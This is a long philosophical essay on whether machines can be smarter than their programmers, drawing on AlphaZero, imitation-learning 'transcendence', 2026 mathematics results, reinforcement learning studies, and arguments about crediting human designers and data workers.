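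Before the lessons, world champions chose AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles. The researchers had selected puzzles that people would find difficult, so this score doesn't measure how often champions go wrong in ordinary games. But it suggests that AlphaZero contained ideas that were unfamiliar to its programmers and to the best human specialists. It is harder to establish that no one had ever had these ideas, because a sample of grandmasters' games doesn't contain everything people know about chess.

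### How a model can exceed its examples

Unlike AlphaZero, language models start by imitating people, but this doesn't necessarily prevent them from outperforming the people they imitate. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and exactly two in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right in 78.4% of cases, more often than any single adviser, even though none of them has learned anything new.

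The benefit of a majority vote depends on how accurate the advisers are and whether they make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time but learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right only 70% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

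In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that training a model to imitate experts can have the effect of such a vote. They call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its training data.

For example, suppose two players supply equal numbers of training examples, and every position has ten possible moves. One player always finds the best move in openings and moves at random in endgames, and the other does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. In the combined examples from either phase, the best move appears 55% of the time and each of the other nine appears 5% of the time. A model that reproduces these proportions is no better than the players, but one that always chooses the most common move finds the best move every time.

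A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as its probabilities indicate, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their simplifying assumptions, a model that copies the proportions exactly can never beat the best expert. A model at a low temperature can, but only if the most likely moves are good enough.

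To test this, they trained models on games from Lichess, a free chess site, leaving out players above a certain rating. The training text included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the players' ratings or the rules. A model could lose a game by repeatedly suggesting illegal moves.

| Highest rating in the training data | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,500 |
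| 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No better than its data |

A player with a 500-point advantage can expect to score about 95% in a match by the usual formula, so the first model was much stronger than anyone it had learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a bad mistake, and a vote removes these mistakes if the players make different ones. Zhang and colleagues link the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data.

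They claim only that a model can remove the errors and biases of individual players. A vote cannot find a move that hardly any player would consider, such as AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, and a rating of 1,500 is far below a grandmaster's. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, uses simulated experts to study how a model can also select the right expert for each question, or combine what different experts know to answer a question none of them could. Large language models have many opportunities to do this, because they learn from the writing of chemists, lawyers and historians who have never met.

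### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics allows a comparison with people far more expert than most programmers. The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, when the research institute Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch said that the tier no longer distinguished between the best models.

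The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch had revised the tier in June, reducing it from 50 problems to 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they probably explain only part of such a large rise. A high score shows that Astra can compete with specialists across many areas of mathematics, but not that it can do what mathematicians collectively cannot, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew the answers.

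Open problems, which nobody is known to have solved, are a better test of whether a machine can go beyond what people know. Epoch has a set of 68 posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. Both solutions go beyond what mathematicians had known about those problems, although some open problems remain open because few people have worked on them. The 66 failures show how different this test is from one that uses problems people have already solved.

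An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the 722 mathematical manuscripts that the company published in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Anyone with the files can run the Lean checker, so readers do not have to trust OpenAI about whether those proofs are valid. But Lean only confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. A mathematician still has to decide whether that statement matches the manuscript's claim, and whether the result is new and important. Outsiders can hardly have done this for 722 manuscripts within a day or two, so we do not yet know how much the model discovered.

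### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Voting and combining sources improve on human examples, but a model could in principle go further through reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero did. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, questioned whether language models do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original "base" models often solved more problems when given many attempts and needing only one correct answer.

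Suppose a base model is right in 2% of its attempts at each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises this to 90% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other. The average chance of solving a problem is then:

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at producing answers it could already have found with enough attempts, and the model may lose the ability to find some others.

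Two replies from the same year dispute this. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, point out that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models. All this work used models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show what longer training has added to the strongest models since.

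The meaning of "already" also matters. Before training, AlphaZero chose its moves more or less at random, and with enough attempts random moves would eventually beat Stockfish. That doesn't mean it could already play chess, any more than Ashby's doodling child was a mathematician. Finding an answer within a few hundred attempts is much more impressive, so the result from Yue and colleagues suggests that the base models had learned something close to the solution. But they had learned it from text that their programmers mostly did not write. The study may limit how much credit reinforcement learning deserves, but it doesn't support the claim that machines can't be smarter than their programmers.

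### Better at a task and smarter overall

A program can score answers to chess and mathematics problems, but choices about what to investigate and judgments about whether a result is worth reporting are harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

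Two papers are a very small sample, the judges assessed attempts at their own questions, and developers have released stronger models since. But the study is unusually relevant to the programmer claim because the agents lost to people who do much the same work as the models' builders.

Strong systems also sometimes make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program that learned largely by self-play and can beat the best human players. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could copy the trick. The language models that ranked 9.11 above 9.9 failed in a similar way.

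Maguire and colleagues quote Turing's 1947 remark that it seemed possible to make a machine display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". Turing thought such a machine could probably play very good chess. An absurd mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, but it is relevant to whether the system is smarter than a person overall.

The answer depends on the task and on whom we compare the system with:

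| System and task | The programmers | The best human specialist | Pooled human knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program at checkers | Better than Samuel, by his account | Worse | Worse |
| AlphaZero at chess | Better | Better | Probably better in some positions |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Probably better than most of them | No direct contest | Not tested, since the answers were known |
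| GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems | No direct contest | No direct contest | Went further on two |

If intelligence means ability at a particular task, AlphaZero is enough to refute the claim that machines cannot be smarter than their programmers. But one person is clearly smarter than another overall if she is at least as good at everything and better at something, and no machine yet meets that standard against its programmers. AlphaZero's programmers could read a newspaper, which AlphaZero could not, and the researchers who rejected the agents' papers were better judges of research than the agents were.

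When a program is better at some tasks and its programmer is better at others, their overall ranking depends on how much each task counts. Suppose a program scores 95 at solving mathematics problems and 30 at choosing research questions, while its programmer scores 60 and 80. The programmer leads 70 to 62.5 if the two abilities count equally, but the program leads about 79 to 65 if solving problems counts three times as much.

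Someone who claims that programs can't be smarter than their programmers can reasonably say that choosing good questions matters more. But to show that no program could ever be smarter overall, they would also have to explain why programs must always score low at choosing questions. A low score today doesn't show this, because scores can rise quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 scores did during 2026.

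## Whose intelligence does a machine display?

Someone can accept that AlphaZero plays better chess than its programmers and still credit the programmers with the intelligence it displays. Defenders of the programmer claim can take this position whenever a program beats its makers, because nothing the program achieves could count against it. We can call the argument for this position the attribution argument.

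1. A machine's abilities derive from human design and human data.
2. When an ability derives from someone's intelligence, the intelligence it displays belongs to that person.
3. So the intelligence a machine displays belongs to people, and the machine has none of its own.

Some people who argue this way credit the programmers. Others credit everyone whose writing, pictures or labels went into the training data.

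### The people behind the machine

The argument fits Block's lookup table best. Block credits all the intelligence it displays to its programmers. Maudlin agrees, writing in his comments on Daily Nous that such a table is not in the least intelligent: "Only the people who programmed it were." The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, who disputes Block's argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, compares the machine's answers to love poetry that one man whispers to another, who recites it to the woman he hopes to win. Chollet goes further than Block by treating the skill of a hand-written chess program as a sign of its developers' intelligence, even though the program works out its moves.

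Halpern compares the computer with a CD player. He thinks people wrongly infer that a good thing must originate wherever they usually find it. By that reasoning, he says, there would have to be an orchestra inside a CD player and a farm in a refrigerator. He also compares the computer to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, who is marvellous but still the servant of Bertie Wooster. This comparison works against him because it shows that a servant can be more intelligent than his master. Jeeves is much cleverer than Bertie and spends most of the novels getting him out of trouble.

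Bender points to the people who produce the data as well as the programmers. She quotes her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, "AI is always people", and cites an estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that data work makes up about 80% of the effort of making a machine learning product. Much of this work is unpaid. Developers train language models on text from the web and from pirated books, and Google has used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, to collect training data for self-driving cars. Other workers label images or rate chatbots' answers, usually for very low pay.

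Bender also describes supposedly automatic systems that hidden workers were running. For example, workers in India handled payments for Amazon's "just walk out" shops, and workers in Mexico took over self-driving cars in the United States when necessary. The attribution argument is correct in these cases, because when the shop appears to recognise what a customer took off the shelf, someone in India may have identified the item.

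Lanier's version appeared in *The New Yorker* in 2023 as "There Is No A.I." In *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI*, a talk he gave about the essay that September, Lanier (2023) proposed that we think of a large model as a collaboration among the people who supplied its data, rather than as a collaborator itself. Discussing the essay with Florence Read for the website UnHerd, he said that AI is "just made of us".

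Lanier compared such systems with the Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and commentary, in an earlier essay for *Tablet*. Both combine the words of many people, but the layout of a Talmud page shows who is commenting, while a chatbot does not show its sources. He wants AI systems to name the people whose work they draw on.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) makes the related proposal that large models are like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, and a shopper can act on it without knowing the details. In the paper's example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of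 other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, is blunter on his website, describing language models as more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds. In *AI as Social Technology*, he and Farrell call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The Catholic Church has taken a similar position. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, concludes that people should regard AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

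Crediting a machine's intelligence to everyone who supplied its data gives little support to the claim that a machine can't be smarter than its programmers. A chatbot that combines what many experts wrote can give answers that none of its programmers could have given, so the intelligence in those answers could be human without being the programmers'.

Several of these writers also don't need the argument's second premise. In another article, *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier grants that the two ways of thinking about AI are technically equivalent. He prefers to speak of collaboration because he thinks treating AI as an alien intelligence paralyses people and leaves them with fewer choices. This may be a good reason to adopt his description, but it doesn't show that the other one is false.

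Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are not intelligent agents because they lack abilities that people and animals have, such as acting in a changing world and revising their picture of it. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have these abilities one day, since human brains have them. So they do not hold that human origins rule out intelligence, a rule that would exclude every machine people build.

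### Teachers, parents and natural selection

Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* considers a form of the attribution argument, the objection that a machine's intelligence only reflects its creator's. He compared this to giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his teaching methods had worked, but would not claim the discoveries as his own unless he had communicated them to the pupil. He might foresee in broad outline what the pupil would do, but not the details.

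The pupil's discovery does derive from the teacher's intelligence, in the sense that the pupil could not have made it without the lessons. So the second premise is false if "derives from" means only "was made possible by". It is much more plausible if "derives from" means "was copied from", since the ingenuity in a proof is not the pupil's when the pupil merely recites what the teacher dictated. But then the first premise is false of many machines. AlphaZero, for example, did not copy its strategy from anyone. The argument seems sound only if we read "derives" loosely in the first premise and strictly in the second.

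A critic can object that Turing's comparison assumes what he needs to show, because a pupil has a mind before the first lesson, and whether a machine has one is in dispute. The objection is fair, and it means the comparison can't establish that any machine is intelligent. But a critic who says the pupil deserves credit for the discovery because the pupil has a mind has switched to a different argument, one that rests on the machine's lack of a mind rather than its human origins. That critic needs Beacom's argument about concepts or Searle's about symbols, and pointing out that people built the machine doesn't help.

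Turing also had a particular kind of machine in mind. Gonçalves (2020) explains in *Machines will think* that Turing wanted a machine to learn for itself, as a child does, so that it would not be limited to situations its designer could imagine. It would have to trade some discipline for initiative. Gonçalves writes elsewhere that the intelligence of these "child machines" was to grow out of their individual experiences. The comparison with a pupil suits such a machine much better than it suits a tax program, which learns nothing.

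Parents are an even stronger example than teachers. A girl inherits her parents' genes, learns to talk from them, and may learn chess from them too. If she becomes a grandmaster, the skill is hers, though her parents can be proud of their part in it.

An animal can have intelligence of its own even when people have shaped it through design and training. This is a reply to the argument that a machine, unlike a child, has no intelligence of its own because it was designed. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs for generations by choosing which dogs should have puppies, and they train each dog for its work. A good dog's skill at moving a nervous flock through a gate depends heavily on this breeding and training, but when we call the dog clever, we don't mean that its breeder is. Dogs were intelligent before anyone bred them, so the example doesn't show that design can create intelligence.

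Natural selection poses a different problem because it produced human intelligence without having any itself. This is not a direct counterexample to the second premise, which concerns only abilities that derive from someone's intelligence. But part of the premise's appeal is the idea that a product's intelligence must first have been in its maker, and natural selection undermines that idea.

The second premise also has an odd consequence. Suppose two robots have identical parts and solve the same problems by the same internal steps, but engineers designed one and the other came together by accident. On this premise, the first robot displays the engineers' intelligence. Nobody's intelligence went into the second, so it must display either its own intelligence or none. The robots' histories affect who deserves credit, but it is hard to see how they could make one robot intelligent and the other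 not.

As Maudlin argues, a robot's history can still be useful evidence when we don't know how the robot works inside. The more researchers learn about a machine's inner workings, the less they have to rely on its history.

The Vatican's own theology also conflicts with the second premise. The Vatican teaches that human abilities and creativity come from God and that human intelligence reflects divine intelligence. If intelligence always belonged to its source, people would have none of their own. The Vatican doesn't believe this, since it holds people responsible for how they use their intelligence.

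A theologian could reply that God creates persons with souls, whereas engineers make tools. But that argument depends on whether something has a soul, not on where its abilities came from. The Vatican likewise denies that AI can think mainly because, it says, AI lacks a body, relationships with people and an openness to truth and goodness.

### Did anyone have the solution first?

Turing's condition was that the teacher had communicated the result. A working test for a machine is whether the particular solution existed in any person's head or in any text before the machine produced it. The machine may only have passed on a solution that already existed, but nobody can have communicated one that didn't.

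A "solution" can mean an answer or the method of reaching it, and a hand-written tax program shows why we need to ask about both. Suppose the law exempts the first £12,000 of income and taxes the rest at 20%. For someone who earned £41,370, the program calculates a bill of £5,874. Perhaps nobody had worked out that figure before, but legislators and programmers had set out every step, and anyone with a pencil could follow them in a minute.

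| Case | Did anyone have the answer first? | Did anyone have the method first? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for conversation | Yes, the programmers recorded every reply | Yes |
| CD player | Yes, the orchestra played every note | Yes |
| Hand-written tax program | Often not | Yes, people wrote every step |
| Chatbot reciting a fact | Yes, in its training text | Recall is enough, although nobody wrote out how the model does it |
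| Strategy learned by self-play | Apparently not, in some cases | People wrote the learning procedure, but not the way of judging positions that it produced |

Halpern's comparison therefore works for the lookup table. It works fairly well for the chatbot that says Canberra is the capital of Australia, and for the tax program if we compare its steps to a composer's score. It fails for AlphaZero, which is more like a CD player that produces good symphonies nobody had composed or performed. We couldn't explain those symphonies by saying that somebody recorded them, so we would want to know what was going on inside the player.

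The test is better at showing that a machine didn't copy than at showing that it did. The network that learned to add on a circle used trigonometry that was already in many books, but nobody had taught it that trigonometry. Similarly, a pupil who works out Pythagoras's theorem without help has done something clever, even though Pythagoras's followers found it first.

It can be hard to establish that a language model's answer was not already in its training text, because the text is too large for anyone to read and the answer may be in an obscure forum post. AlphaZero trained on no human games, so it is a clearer case, though not a certain one.

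A new answer also has to be a good one, since a long string of random digits is almost always new too.

The job application that Farrell and colleagues describe falls between these cases. Its phrases resemble ones that thousands of applicants have used, but no one had already written that letter for that nurse, who wants to leave a hospital job for one in a prison. Most people who write such letters also borrow phrases, so borrowing alone doesn't show that choosing and arranging them took no intelligence.

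An even harder case is a solution whose parts were all in print but which nobody had put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described blood changes in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while another group reported that fish oil could have the opposite effects. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. Every fact he used came from someone else, yet people rightly credit him with the suggestion.

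If a language model makes a connection of this kind, critics can't dismiss it by saying that everything was already in the data. Farrell and colleagues themselves think that large models could be used to find patterns across human knowledge that are "invisible to any particular human". Such a pattern would come from human writing even though no human had thought of it. "Cultural technologies", their name for the models, could still be a good one, but it would not follow that the discovery belonged to the people who wrote the text.

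### Cause, credit and responsibility

The attribution argument also draws strength from running together three questions:

- Who caused the machine to have the ability?
- Who deserves credit or payment for it?
- Who is responsible if it does harm?

Suppose radiologists label 100,000 scans, engineers train a model on them, and the model learns to detect a sign of early cancer that no radiologist had noticed. The radiologists, the engineers and the patients who let the hospital use their scans all helped to cause this ability. The radiologists deserve payment for their labels. If the model misses a tumour because the hospital used it on a type of scan it was never meant for, the hospital is to blame. Deciding who contributed, who should be paid and who is to blame does not settle whether the model is intelligent.

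Who should be paid, and how much, depends on who did the work, what they agreed to and who profits. Bender points out that Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with specialist gig workers, was valued at $10 billion by late 2025, while most data workers earn very little. Farrell and colleagues describe an old conflict between people who produce information and those who distribute it, who profit when they can get it cheaply. Lanier suggests calculating how much each person's contribution influenced a model's answer, which would help identify whom to pay.

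These complaints would be just as serious if the models were intelligent. A university owes its lecturers their salaries even though the students they teach are intelligent. Under Lanier's calculation, many writers would be paid for a chatbot's answers, but few chess players would be paid for AlphaZero's moves, because it learned without their games. That difference would not make AlphaZero more intelligent than the chatbot.

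Responsibility for harm is a separate question. Halpern says that when a robot kills someone, the blame lies with its programmer or with the commander who sent it into a situation that required common sense, never with the robot. He thinks we should ask whether the designer or the operator is better placed to decide. The crew of a missile defence system may have no time to correct its designers' decisions, but someone directing a drone at a terrorist leader should be able to call off the attack until the last second.

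Halpern illustrates the confusion with a US Senate hearing in April 1984 about a proposed system of orbiting lasers that would destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. Officials said the system might have to act too quickly for the president to be consulted, and senators were outraged that a computer would decide. He thinks both sides misunderstood the issue, because the president would still be giving the orders, but in advance, through a program, instead of by word of mouth. This is a sensible account of who would be responsible for the result. But the computer's ability to tell a missile launch from a false alarm would not depend on who had authorised it.

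In practice it can be hard to find the responsible person. Bender lists four obstacles identified by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: many people contribute to a system, software licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer is convenient to blame. The Vatican adds that the workings of deep neural networks are hard to understand. It insists that only people are moral agents, and that developers of AI systems share responsibility with their users.

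We can call a machine intelligent and still hold someone else responsible for what it does. Some people may resist the description because they reasonably fear that the machine's owners will use it as an excuse. But a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite however clever the dog is, and an employer can be liable for a brilliant employee's mistakes. According to Will Conner's comments on Daily Nous, the *Nature* commentary also separates intelligence from responsibility, saying that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

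Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, also distinguished ability from responsibility. In a 1976 passage that Bender quotes, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but says people ought not to give them such tasks because nobody knows how to make a computer wise.
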